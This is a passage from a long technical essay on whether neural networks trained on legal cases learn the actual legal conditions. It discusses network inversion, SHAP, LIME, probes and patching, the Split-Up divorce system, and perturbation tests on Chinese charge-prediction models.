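A developer can create training cases only for conditions she has thought of. In the early 1990s, supporters of neural networks hoped that inspecting the trained network would reveal the conditions she had missed. This works only if someone inspecting the network can notice such a condition without having built a test for it.

### From outcomes back to facts

In 1993, Bench-Capon tried inspecting the network by inverting it. He made the outcome the single input and the 64 facts the outputs, then trained the network on the reversed data. Every fact is a number between 0 and 1, so when the input is 1, for entitled, the outputs form a profile of an entitled claimant. A fact unrelated to the outcome should come out near 0.5, so he ranked the facts by their distance from 0.5.

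A network that receives only the outcome can at best learn the average of each fact among claimants with that outcome. The last column of the table gives those averages for valid claims, calculated from the rule and the feature ranges in the later version of the data.

| Fact | Output for "entitled" | Average among valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Married to the patient | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 | 0 |
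| Five contribution years | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise feature 8 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise feature 16 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | about 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Marriage, absence, capital, age and the five contribution years ranked in the top nine. Two noise features came next, ahead of sex. Bench-Capon suspected a spurious correlation, but chance could hardly produce one this large, because the average of a noise feature among 1,200 valid claims should be within a few hundredths of 0.5. Imprecise training is a more likely cause, and it might also explain why sex is so far from its expected value. Whatever the cause, someone who did not know the law would have no reason to select sex as a relevant feature and leave out noise feature 8.

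The profile also reveals little about how the original networks decided claims. It gives age a value of 0.779, yet two of the three original networks ignored age. The inverted network had learned that successful claimants are old, which is a fact about the cases. Both of Bench-Capon's training sets contained the same kind of valid claims, so the profile would have looked much the same for the networks that ignored distance as for the ones he retrained to use it.

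A profile of the cases could still help a developer who compared it with the network's behaviour. Hunter suggested testing a network by changing one fact in a case to see whether the prediction changes. A developer who knew nothing about pensions could take a successful claim, lower the age from 70 to 30, and find that the network still predicts success. She could then check the records and find that none of the 1,200 successful claimants was under 60, which would be a good reason to suspect a missing condition. She would have to vary facts in pairs to find the distance condition this way, and 64 facts make 2,016 pairs.

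Bench-Capon did not try this comparison, and on real records it would probably raise false alarms, because successful claimants may share features that the law does not require. For instance, if nobody under 60 applies, every successful claimant will be at least 60 whether or not the law has an age limit.

### Why the distance condition disappears

Distance and patient type were closer to 0.5 than sex was. Bench-Capon expected this, because either can take any value as long as the combination is right.

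| Patient type | Distance | Condition met? | After a change of patient type |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient (0) | Near (0) | Yes | No |
| In-patient (0) | Far (1) | No | Yes |
| Out-patient (1) | Near (0) | No | Yes |
| Out-patient (1) | Far (1) | Yes | No |

Spouses of in-patients meet the condition in one of two rows, as do spouses of out-patients. The same is true for near and far distances. Patient type is 0 in one of the two "yes" rows and 1 in the other, so it averages 0.5, as does distance. Steging and colleagues explain that inverting a network that handles such a condition perfectly would therefore still give 0.5 for both facts.

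Other methods that score each input separately by its average effect have the same limitation. Changing the patient type turns a yes into a no in half of the rows and a no into a yes in the other half, so the average effect is zero. A method that averages the size of each effect, regardless of direction, would give patient type the highest possible score, since the answer changes in every row. But that score would not show that the effect of patient type depends on distance.

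### Turning a network into rules

Rule extraction aims to describe a trained network by readable rules that closely match its predictions. Some methods work on one unit at a time, an approach that *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) calls decompositional. Alexander and Mozer compare a unit's weights with templates that each represent an "n of m" rule, such as "at least four of these five inputs are on". They choose the nearest template and measure how badly it fits:

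```
Extraction error = 100% × ‖t − w‖² / ‖w‖²
```

Here *w* is the list of the unit's weights, *t* is the template, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of squares. If a unit had weights of 4.4, 3.6, 4, 4 and 4 on the five contribution years, a template with 4 in every place would have an error of only 0.4%. The contributions condition has exactly this form, but the distance condition does not, because simple n-of-m rules cannot express XOR.

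Aikenhead describes a French project, MAIRILOG, in which Laurent Bochereau and colleagues proposed extracting logical rules from a trained legal network for use in a conventional rule-based program. He thought the approach would share the limitations of other programs that induce rules from cases, since they all depend on statistical analysis of the data.

Bench-Capon had no difficulty with the marriage and absence conditions, and he could estimate the capital limit by plotting the network's output against capital. But he had no way to tell which facts to combine, or how, and another published technique also failed to find the combinations. He concluded that a network could help someone test and refine a hypothesis about the rule, but was less useful for forming one.

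Even a perfect extraction from a network that ignores age and distance would list only the other four conditions. Extraction can also miss conditions that the network has learned. Some methods disregard the weights and build rules that imitate the network's answers on sample claims. Suppose a network has learned all six conditions but the extracted rules leave out age. On type A claims, where hardly anyone fails on age alone, the rules would still agree with the network more than 99.9% of the time.

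### How SHAP and LIME assign credit

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a network's output for a particular case. SHAP builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Applied to a benefit claim, it works as follows:

1. Start with the network's average output over a set of reference claims.
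2. Reveal the claimant's facts one at a time. After each one, fill in the facts that are still hidden with values from the reference claims and average the network's outputs. Credit any change in this average to the fact just revealed.
3. Do this for every order in which the facts could appear, and average the credits for each fact.

In symbols, let v(S) be the average output when only the facts in the set S are known. The score for fact *i* is then:

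```
score(i) = average, over all orders, of  v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)
```

For each order, *S* is the set of facts revealed before *i*. The scores add up to the output for this claim minus the average output. With 64 facts there are far too many orders to try them all, so the software estimates the scores.

Suppose a network applies only the distance condition, and the four rows of the table are equally common. Its average output is 0.5. For an in-patient's spouse who lives nearby, revealing the patient type first leaves the average at 0.5, and revealing the distance then raises it to 1. In the other order, the patient type produces the whole increase. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each fact scores 0.25. For an in-patient's spouse who lives far away, each scores −0.25. The scores cancel when averaged over the four rows, but SHAP's summary plots usually average their absolute values, so both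 facts would appear in the plot. In this respect SHAP improves on the inverted network.

LIME makes many altered copies of a claim, gets the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the facts to those outputs. The weights are the explanation. For the distance condition, the best weighted sum would give both facts a weight of zero if all four rows counted equally. But LIME counts copies that resemble the original claim more heavily, so both facts get some weight.

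A fact that never affects the output gets a SHAP score of zero if the calculation is exact. But a high score does not mean that the network uses the fact correctly. If age alone decided claims and ages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, age would have an average absolute score of 0.48 in a network that had learned the correct pensionable age of 60, and 0.495 in one that had wrongly learned 45.

### What the scores revealed about the benefit networks

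Steging and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to networks trained on the hospital benefit, using 500 claims from a type A test set. LIME has no procedure for combining explanations of single claims, so they used SHAP to summarize the results across claims. They also examined ten LIME explanations for each of the 12 combinations of network design, training data type and training set size, and found none that contradicted the SHAP results.

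For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, SHAP ranked most of the relevant facts above the noise features. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 highest-scoring facts, and distance scored about as low as the noise. Steging and colleagues conclude that SHAP detected the fault, since this network had failed the dedicated distance test. They do not mention age as an exception, although the network had also done badly on the age test.

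Detecting the fault also required knowing that patient type and distance ought to matter. Someone without that knowledge would have seen their low scores and taken them for two more noise features. Attribution is more helpful when a network relies on something that anyone can see is irrelevant. Steging and colleagues cite an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a program mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background.

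After training on 50,000 type A cases, the network looked much better under SHAP, which now gave high scores to patient type and distance and lower scores to the noise features. Of the relevant features, only sex scored low, which is reasonable because it matters for so few claimants. Yet the network had scored 64% on the dedicated distance test, where granting every claim would score 50%. It was using patient type and distance, but not as the rule requires, and Steging and colleagues conclude that "it is also possible to know what is important without knowing why".

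One individual explanation hinted that the network was not applying the rule on patient type and distance. The claimant was a woman of 84 with four paid years, £1,569 in capital and a husband who was an out-patient 74 miles away. The network correctly found her entitled, but both methods attributed little of that result to patient type and distance. Under the rule, these two facts decide her case, because she would lose the benefit if she lived 30 miles away. Perhaps the network relied on them mainly in claims that were doubtful on other grounds, which would raise their average scores over 500 claims without making them decisive for her.

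### Reading and changing the hidden units

Unlike SHAP and LIME, which use only a network's inputs and outputs, probes and interventions examine its internal activity. To probe a benefit network for the age condition, a developer would run several thousand claims through it and record the activity of the hidden units on each. She would label each claim by whether the claimant was of pensionable age, then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity. If the classifier did well on new claims, the hidden units would contain information about pensionable age.

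But even an untrained network with random weights passes on some information about age, because every hidden unit adds up all its inputs, including age. A probe could therefore detect age even in a network that awards the benefit to small children.

An intervention changes part of the internal activity, keeps everything else the same, and measures the effect on the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes two main forms. Ablation sets the activity to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the activity the network produces for a different input. In the benefit example, the developer could run the network on a valid claim from a woman of 62, then on an otherwise identical claim from a woman of 30. She would copy the activity of selected hidden units from the second run into the first. If the output fell from near 1 to near 0, the decision would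 depend on information about age in those units.

In a network with one hidden layer, copying all the hidden units at once has the same effect as changing the woman's age in the input. A response curve already shows whether age matters, so patching is not needed for that. Patching also shows where in the network the information has its effect, which matters for the stricter standard that each condition should have its own internal state.

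Researchers disagree about how much an intervention proves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that probing can identify correlations, while patching allows "definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's more cautious view that patching is evidence of a causal contribution in a particular setup, not a complete explanation of how the model works. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that the results depend on how researchers alter the input and which output they measure. The caution seems right for the age example, because patching between women of 62 and 30 would have the same effect whether the network had learned a limit of 45 or 60.

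Both methods also require someone to name the condition in advance. A probe needs claims labelled by whether they meet the condition, and patching needs two claims that differ in whether they meet it.

### Legal concepts inside language models

Few researchers have applied these methods to models trained on legal decisions. Some have probed models that predict charges in Chinese criminal cases. Otherwise, the closest work from 2026 examines general language models, which are not trained specifically on case outcomes.

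Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ablation on seven large language models in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese, American and Swiss law, and on four other tasks, including mathematics and medicine. To find the units important to each task, they multiplied each unit's activity by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changed with that activity. This estimates how much the probability would fall if the unit were set to zero. They then set the top 0.5% of units to zero. On the Chinese questions, the score of one model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 68% to 0.1%, while setting the same number of random units to zero left it at 66%.

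This collapse is so large that it is hard to interpret. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers at all, since a model that had only forgotten the law could still guess, and guessing on multiple-choice questions scores well above zero. The random comparison was also less stable in other models. For example, silencing random units raised Gemma-3-12B's score on the Chinese questions from 29% to 52%. When Onami and colleagues excluded the units that mattered for all seven tasks, silencing the remaining units for a task mostly affected only that task. This suggests that some units matter particularly for legal questions, but it does not connect any of them to a single legal condition.

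In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for individual legal concepts, using the 26 factors of CATO, a well-known program for arguing about trade secrets. One factor is that the defendant obtained the information by deception, and another is that the plaintiff took no security measures. Language models generated and labelled 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. Human checkers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 sampled passages.

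Zhang and Ashley trained probes on the internal activity of three small open models while the models processed these passages. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a passage with the factor gets a higher score than a passage without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best probe reached at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did almost as well, so the probes may have picked up typical wording, such as "no access controls", rather than the legal idea it expresses. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages in which the wording stays similar but the legal facts change, for example when someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

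Zhang and Ashley also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, here between 16,384 and 65,536 per layer. At each model's middle layer, the best single feature for a factor had an average AUC of about 0.95, against about 0.55 for five random features. Some factors shared a feature. For example, in the smallest Qwen model, the same feature best predicted both that someone could discover the information by reverse engineering and that the defendant had done so. These are different facts in law, and a system that relied on this feature alone could confuse them. Zhang and Ashley did not alter any feature to test its effect, so it is unknown whether the models' answers depend on these features.

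Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without legal labels, so it might reveal a condition that nobody had listed. Zhang and Ashley did not test this, because they used the labels to choose which features to examine. Without labels, someone would have to work out what thousands of features mean. A sparse autoencoder also could not reveal a condition that the network had never learned to represent.

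## Networks trained on real decisions in the 1990s

Bench-Capon invented his cases, but other researchers in the 1990s trained networks on real court decisions, for which nobody had a complete rule to compare the networks with. Governatori and colleagues (2022) note in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* that the early researchers wanted to know whether networks could model legal reasoning and how much each piece of information influenced a decision. They did not compete for the best prediction score, which is common now. People did much of the legal work before training by reading the cases and entering only the facts they considered relevant.

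### French, Dutch and English cases

Laurent Bochereau, Danièle Bourcier and Paul Bourgine (1991) trained a network on a small collection of French Council of State opinions on municipal law. To find out what it had learned, they generated combinations of facts, ran them through the network and turned its answers into rules. If the set of combinations is complete, this method reveals any fact that makes no difference to the network's answers. A lawyer would have to read the rules to judge whether that fact should make a difference under French law.

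PROLEXS, a Dutch system for landlord and tenant law that G. J. van Opdorp and colleagues described in the same year, used a neural network for a narrower task. According to Aikenhead, the network was one part of a larger program and decided only whether an open-textured term applied. In an earlier version, one stored case gave 10 points for a tenant over 65, 20 for a room colder than 13°C and 15 for winter. The network instead learned such weights from cases. The team claimed that the learned weights were more discerning, but there was no agreed set to check them against because experts had struggled to assign weights themselves.

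John Hobson and David Slee (1993–94) trained a network on cases under England's Theft Act 1968. The inputs were concepts from the wording of the Act. Aikenhead's diagram shows four: whether the defendant acted dishonestly, believed she had a legal right to the property, believed it was lost, and was deemed to intend to deprive the owner of it permanently. The output was the verdict. According to Hunter, the training cases were leading precedents supplemented with invented ones. Aikenhead points out that success meant only that the network classified a case as its creators would have from the same inputs.

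The network had four yes-or-no inputs, so a lawyer could compare its answers with the Act for all 16 combinations. But this would test only the easier part of the decision. A theft trial may depend on whether the defendant was dishonest, and Hobson and Slee decided that themselves before giving the case to the network.

### Dividing property after a divorce

The best documented system of the period is Split-Up, which predicts how Australian judges divide a couple's property. In *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997) recount that a Family Court judge asked them for such a system in 1991, and that they hesitated because the Family Law Act leaves judges so much discretion. The Act lists factors to consider, such as each partner's contributions and future needs, but does not give their relative importance. Two judges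 can therefore agree on the facts and the law and still lawfully award different percentages.

The researchers used networks only where this discretion mattered. A judge first decides which assets to divide. For this step, an experienced legal aid lawyer drew 51 diagrams in thirteen one-hour sessions, and the diagrams became ordinary rules. The judge then decides what percentage each partner gets. Experts listed 94 factors relevant to the percentage, or 99 by the 1997 count.

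Zeleznikow (2005) explains in *Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment* that a single network with 94 inputs would have needed tens of thousands of cases by the usual rules of thumb, but the researchers had only 103. They had started with about 400 unreported judgments, but many were unsuitable because they also decided who would get custody of the children. Many of the 94 factors were also missing from individual cases, since a childless marriage has no values for factors about children.

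The solution was to divide the prediction into 35 small tasks. Experts arranged the factors in a hierarchy, so that the answer to one task becomes an input to the next. For example, one task is to assess the husband's overall contributions relative to his wife's, given the length of the marriage and how his direct contributions, indirect contributions and homemaking each compare with hers. That result, relative future needs and the couple's wealth then determine the percentage. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (*Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, 2000) report that small networks learned 20 of the 35 tasks from cases, while experts supplied rules for the other 15.

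The researchers measured errors in steps along a network's list of possible answers. If the answers are "much more", "more", "about the same", "less" and "far less", predicting "more" when the correct answer is "less" is an error of two steps. If a network selected two neighbouring answers, its prediction was counted as halfway between them. To estimate performance on new cases, the researchers repeatedly trained the networks on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of cases with errors of each size for four of the networks.

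| Network | Units per layer | Half a step or more | One step or more | Two steps or more | Three steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage split | 15, 12, 13 | 31% | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| Relative contributions | 20, 8, 5 | 27% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Relative needs | 8, 3, 5 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One partner's needs | 14, 3, 4 | 30% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

These figures are for individual networks. When the networks are used together, a mistake about contributions would pass into the network that predicts the percentage, so the complete system could be less accurate than any single network in the table.

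The networks' scores also need to be compared with the score of a fixed guess. Hunter (2000), in *Near Knowledge*, lists seven real divorces in which the wife received between 50% and 70% of the property. Someone who always predicted 60% would have been within ten points every time. Zeleznikow and Stranieri considered a five-point difference minor and a 20-point difference an error. If the awards in their 103 cases were similarly close together, a network could have avoided large errors without using any of the factors.

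The researchers also compared Split-Up's predictions with those of eight lawyers on three cases. *A hybrid rule – neural approach for the automation of legal reasoning* (Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues, 1999) describes the results as favourable. According to the later account, some of the system's conclusions differed substantially from the lawyers', most likely because the training set was so small. Three cases are far too few to show which of 94 factors the system uses correctly.

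### From finding conditions to weighing factors

In Bench-Capon's experiment, the network had to learn that age mattered and 52 other inputs did not. Experts had already chosen the relevant factors for Split-Up, so its networks only had to learn how much weight to give each one. Whether they learned the legal conditions therefore depends on whether they weigh those factors as judges do. No single set of weights is correct, since judges may lawfully differ.

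A network could still fail to use a factor it had been given. Suppose the partner who had contributed less in the 103 cases nearly always had the greater future needs. The awards would then show the combined effect of the two factors but not how much each mattered, and a network that relied almost entirely on one of them could fit the cases well. It would go wrong when the partner who had contributed more also had the greater needs. This is the same problem as the missing row in the two-condition table, except that the network gets a percentage wrong instead of a yes or no.

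The division into small tasks makes such a fault easier to find. The network for the final percentage has 15 inputs because each of its three factors has five possible values. Only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations exist, so an expert could read the network's answer to each, whereas the hospital benefit had billions of possible claims. The expert could notice some mistakes without knowing the correct weights. For instance, the husband's percentage should never fall when his relative contributions rise and the other two factors stay the same. The result model of precedent places this same constraint on later courts. But 103 cases cannot cover all 125 combinations, so some of the answers must be extrapolations.

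Such a check would not reveal a factor that the experts had left off their list. The researchers chose the task partly because the experts thought they had left out few useful factors. They did not attempt child custody, because the experts could not list in advance everything that might affect a child's welfare.

### Explanations that do not depend on the network

Split-Up explains its predictions using the argument form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in 1958. It has data, a claim, a warrant that justifies the step from the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. In one example, the data are that the husband contributed much more than the wife, that their future needs are similar, and that the marriage is of average wealth. The claim is that the husband will probably receive 65% of the property. A user who asks why sees the data first. If she questions the reasoning,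 she sees the warrant, which is that the law rewards past contributions and takes significant future needs into account. The backing is a section of the Act and a precedent.

The experts wrote this material in advance. Zeleznikow and Stranieri state that an explanation is "independent of the inferencing method used to produce the claim". The user would therefore read the same explanation even if the network had learned to ignore future needs. She can learn from it which factors are legally relevant, but not which ones affected the prediction.

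A second example shows how the system's conclusion could differ from the one its warrant supports. The husband has contributed much more than the wife both directly and indirectly, and about as much as she has as a homemaker. The system concludes that he has contributed much more overall, and the warrant is that the three kinds of contribution have equal weight. If the five possible answers are numbered from −2 to 2, equal weights give (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33, which is closer to "more" (1) than to "much more" (2). This numbering is crude, and the length of the marriage also counts. But the network learned its weights from cases, and its training did not require them to be equal.

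The researchers defend this separation by appealing to legal realism, which holds that judges often reach a decision first and then find a rule to justify it. On that view, Split-Up does what judges do, and the researchers openly call its explanations rationalisations. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to imitate judges, but it does not help a husband who wants to know whether his health affected the prediction.

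### Rules or typical cases

If judges do not decide by applying rules, a network that predicted their decisions perfectly might not be applying a rule either. The German legal theorist Lothar Philipps asked in the title of a 1989 paper whether legal decisions are made by applying rules or by recognising prototypes. If judges apply rules, they check each condition, and one unmet condition can be enough for a refusal. If they recognise prototypes, they see that a new case resembles a typical one, and a missing feature weakens the resemblance but may not change the result.

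A child of six who meets all five of the hospital benefit's other conditions differs from a typical successful claimant only in age. Someone who judged by overall resemblance might well pay her, as two of Bench-Capon's first three networks would have done, but the rule requires refusal. For a benefit with strict conditions, recognising typical cases can therefore match outcomes without capturing the conditions themselves. For dividing property, where judges must balance many factors under the statute, it may be a fair description of the task.

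In 1999, Philipps and Giovanni Sartor argued that neural networks could let legal computing do more than deduce outcomes from rules. It could also reason by analogy, learn from examples, and cope with vague standards or contradictory data. Philipps had built a network that divides liability for car accidents as German courts do. According to Aikenhead, it finds a compromise between contradictory precedents.

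This follows from how such networks learn. If two training cases have identical facts but different outcomes, no single output can match both, and under the common squared-error measure the smallest total error comes from their average:

```
error(o) = (o − y₁)² + (o − y₂)²   is smallest when   o = (y₁ + y₂) / 2
```

If one court held a driver 60% liable and another held her 80% liable on the same facts, the network would tend towards 70%, which either court might accept. But if one court granted a benefit and another refused it, the average would be 0.5, which neither grants nor refuses the benefit. Aikenhead therefore doubts that compromise is always legally desirable, and contrasts this averaging with Paul Thagard's program ECHO, which chooses between competing accounts of a case.

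Split-Up's creators expected contradictions, because judges may weigh the factors differently, but they removed cases that experts considered wrongly decided. Removing these cases moved the training data away from what judges actually did and toward the experts' view of the law. When judges disagree because of their own biases, Hunter recommends instead giving the network the judge's name as an input, so that it can predict the bias.

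### Hunter's criticism of the data

Hunter thought neural networks could work in law, but that most researchers had trained them on the wrong cases. He objected that they used too few, since a statistical method needs hundreds or preferably thousands of cases. He also objected to the use of leading cases, such as those that Hobson and Slee used. Courts decide leading cases because they are unusual, so they are a poor sample of how courts normally decide. He made the same objection to a program by Alan Tyree that derived a decision tree from eight English cases on lost property, so the objection was not specific to neural networks.

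Hunter's third complaint was that a developer who invents cases from a rule and trains a network on them can at best get back the rule, which a conventional program could have applied directly. In 1999, he called Bench-Capon's experiment the most methodologically appropriate of the early studies, but said it was not about legal neural networks at all, because both the training and test cases came from rules.

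Hunter argues that a few prototypical cases are not worth using either. He imagines a network with two inputs, driving and drunk, trained on two cases: a drunk driver who lost her licence and a sober driver who kept hers. He says the network will give the expected answer after enough training, but a rule would do so more efficiently. This concedes too much, because both people were driving, so the cases do not show that driving matters. The network might also predict that a drunk passenger would lose her licence.

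Hunter's advice to use large numbers of routine cases suits his aim of predicting outcomes, but it is less suited to learning the legal conditions behind them. A leading case often depends on one disputed point while the rest is settled, so it resembles a single-failure case. Leaving such cases out may remove the examples that show the effect of each condition most clearly. Split-Up followed a similar policy to Hunter's. It was trained on commonplace cases and used landmark precedents only as backing for its explanations, where they could not affect the predicted percentage.

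Verheij replied in 2012 that Hunter had missed the importance of Bench-Capon's results for law. The experiment showed that the patterns in a set of decisions need not determine the rules that produced them. But Verheij agreed that it left out much that is typical of law. The networks could not adapt to new circumstances or insights or take account of a landmark precedent, and they did not represent the values that guide decisions. He believed that Bench-Capon privately agreed, since he spent much of the following years working on arguments from cases and values.

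### What real cases gain and lose

Hunter's objection is a good reason not to use the 1993 experiment as a model of how courts decide. The experiment still shows that a network can score highly without learning one of the conditions, because one clear example is enough to show this. It cannot show how often this happens with real decisions, which depends on which cases reach a court and why they fail.

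Real cases could in principle answer that question, but they bring back the difficulty that Bench-Capon had avoided, as Hunter's example of seven divorce cases illustrates. He simplified each case to three facts and asked whether the property was split roughly equally, defined as the wife receiving between 45% and 60%.

| Wife working? | Wealthy couple? | Children? | Number of cases | Equal split? |
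|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | No |
| No | Yes or no | No | 0 | Unknown |

A standard program for building decision trees, ID3, found a rule that fits all seven cases. Another rule of the same size fits them equally well:

```
Rule found by ID3:   equal split ⇔ working ∧ (wealthy ∨ ¬children)
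Alternative rule:    equal split ⇔ ¬children ∨ (working ∧ wealthy)
```

The two rules disagree only about couples without children in which the wife does not work, and none of the seven couples is like that. One could look up the correct answer for the hospital benefit, but the judges here had no formula, so even a family lawyer could offer only an opinion. Both rules are short enough for people to debate, and Hunter questions the first rule's implication that judges should split a wealthy, working couple's property equally whether or not they have children.

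More cases would help, and family law has more than most fields. Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimated that about 1,000 Australian divorces a year ended in a judgment on disputed matters, compared with fewer than twenty cases in most other civil fields. But judicial practice changes, and their training cases dated from 1993. Most came from the Melbourne region, and users commented that the system reflected the thinking of Melbourne judges. Politicians were also calling for a presumption that both partners had contributed equally. If Parliament had adopted it, the developers could have replaced the network for contributions and kept many of the others, which would have been impossible with a single large network.

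Few researchers built on this design at the time. Governatori and colleagues describe a sharp decline in published work on neural networks in law between 1999 and 2017, which they attribute partly to the shortage of data and the difficulty of justifying a network's answers. When researchers returned to neural networks, they trained them mainly on large collections of legal text, and experts did little to select the relevant facts.

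## Changing the facts of real cases

Bench-Capon could test what a network had learned about pensionable age by changing one number and leaving the other 63 inputs alone. This is harder with a model that reads case descriptions in ordinary language. One sentence may give the defendant's age and another may mention that he was on his way home from school, so anyone who wants to vary his age has to rewrite the text.

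In a perturbation test, someone changes or deletes one legally relevant fact in a real case, leaves the rest of the description as it was, and checks whether the prediction changes as the law requires. If the original case met every condition, the altered version is a single-failure case. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, combine this test with its opposite, in which the change is legally irrelevant and the prediction should stay the same. If x is a case, f the model and τ the edit, the two requirements are:

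```
Relevant change:     f(τ(x)) = the outcome the law requires for τ(x)
Irrelevant change:   f(τ(x)) = f(x)
```

A model needs to change its answer when a relevant fact changes and keep it when an irrelevant fact changes. Meeting only one of these requirements is not enough, because a model that predicts a conviction in every case never responds to an irrelevant change, and a model that guesses at random will often change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

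### What can go wrong with a rewritten text

Even a careful edit changes the wording as well as the law, and a model may respond only to the wording. *LexFlip* (2026) tests whether software detects small edits to legal texts, such as replacing the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). It acknowledges that such an edit isolates the legal change only when compared with a control paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

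The control matters because predictions can be unstable. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), five language models each decided 30 European human rights cases. Rewording the question, with the facts and the law unchanged, altered between 14% and 23% of a model's verdicts. Asking about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights altered between 31% and 59%. Without the rewording test, one would overestimate how much the models were responding to the law. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions even when the wording was identical.

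An unchanged prediction is easier to interpret than a changed one. If an edit makes a guilty defendant innocent and the model still predicts a conviction, instability cannot explain the mistake.

An edit may also fail to change the legal outcome. If a defendant stole from three shops and the new text gives an innocent explanation for only one of the thefts, he is still guilty. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of guilty and innocent cases. To avoid this problem, it requires the change to cover every act that could establish the charge. The model must also replace any sentence that contradicts the new fact, and may alter only one element of the offence. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) starts from real Chinese judgments, finds the sentences that state a given fact and replaces only those. It submits each version separately so the model being tested cannot compare them.

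### Five models and the four elements of a crime

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines five models that predict charges in Chinese criminal cases. The models are old and small by today's standards, but the study directly tests whether training on decided cases teaches a model the conditions of a crime.

A charge prediction model reads a description of the facts and names the charge, such as theft or fraud. Chinese judges nearly all justify their decisions by the four elements theory, which requires four conditions for every crime:

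- The subject is the person or organisation that committed the offence and can bear criminal responsibility. For theft, this means anyone aged 16 or over.
- The object is the person, thing or interest that the law protects and the offence harms. For theft, it is public or private property.
- The conduct is the harmful act, such as stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly.
- The mental state is intent or negligence. Theft requires intent and the purpose of illegal possession.

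A defendant is guilty only if all four elements are present, so the rule has the same form as the rule for the hospital benefit. An and colleagues give the example of a bus passenger who picks up a wallet his neighbour dropped. He gets off to return it, cannot find the owner, and is arrested on suspicion of theft. He is innocent because he never meant to keep the wallet.

The training data came from CAIL, a widely used collection of Chinese criminal cases, all of which ended in a conviction. An and colleagues added innocent defendants from prosecutors' published decisions not to prosecute. Most of these decisions were unsuitable, because prosecutors also drop cases for reasons other than innocence, such as the defendant's death. Two law graduates read each decision and kept 462. Half of these, about 231, went into the training set.

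| Model | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Reads the text in both directions and gives some words more weight | 82.4% |
| TopJudge | Predicts the charge, the relevant law and the sentence together | 82.7% |
| FewShot | Predicts ten legal attributes as well as the charge | 82.9% |
| BERT | General language model, further trained on charges | 90.4% |
| Lawformer | Language model for Chinese legal texts, further trained on charges | 91.0% |

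An and colleagues also had two law graduates label the sentences in 685 cases by the elements they concerned. The cases covered seven easily confused charges, including robbery, negligent homicide and misappropriation of funds. The graduates' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so which element a sentence concerns is partly a matter of judgement.

### Finding the elements inside the models

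In the first test, An and colleagues used probes to check whether the models' internal activity on a sentence showed which elements the sentence concerned. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels it finds). Random labelling scored 19 to 27 out of 100, depending on the charge, and probes on the five models scored 51 to 85.

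An and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the elements, but probes on three language models never trained to predict charges did at least as well, scoring between 60 and 86. Ordinary knowledge of language is often enough for this task, since anyone who understands "car crash" can tell that it describes conduct. The task also does not require a model to determine whether an element is satisfied. For example, "he was 14" and "he was 40" both concern the subject, but only the second allows a conviction for theft.

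Training on charges slightly lowered the scores. On corruption cases, BERT's score fell from 67.0 to 62.0 and Lawformer's from 66.9 to 66.0. An and colleagues attribute the drop to phrases that usually accompany a particular charge. Their example is misappropriation of funds, where the conduct element requires, among other things, that the defendant did not return the money before the investigation. In one case, a man kept 131,000 yuan of his company's money and had not paid it back, which is part of the offence. In another, a man took 140,000 yuan and did not pay it back after the investigation had begun. The offence was already complete by then, so this failure is not part of any element. Lawformer had learned to associate "did not pay back money" with the conduct element regardless of context.

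The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the models linked such phrases to elements too readily, precision should fall more than recall. It did for most charges, but for misappropriation of funds, the charge in the example, recall fell more in both BERT and Lawformer.

### Rewriting a case to fit a different charge

For the second test, An and colleagues chose pairs of charges that differ in one element. Snatching a bag, for example, is forcible seizure, but it becomes robbery if the person is armed. They took 200 cases of forcible seizure and added that the defendant was armed with a knife. In another version, he had a baton, which appears much less often in such descriptions. A model that had learned the condition should respond to both weapons.

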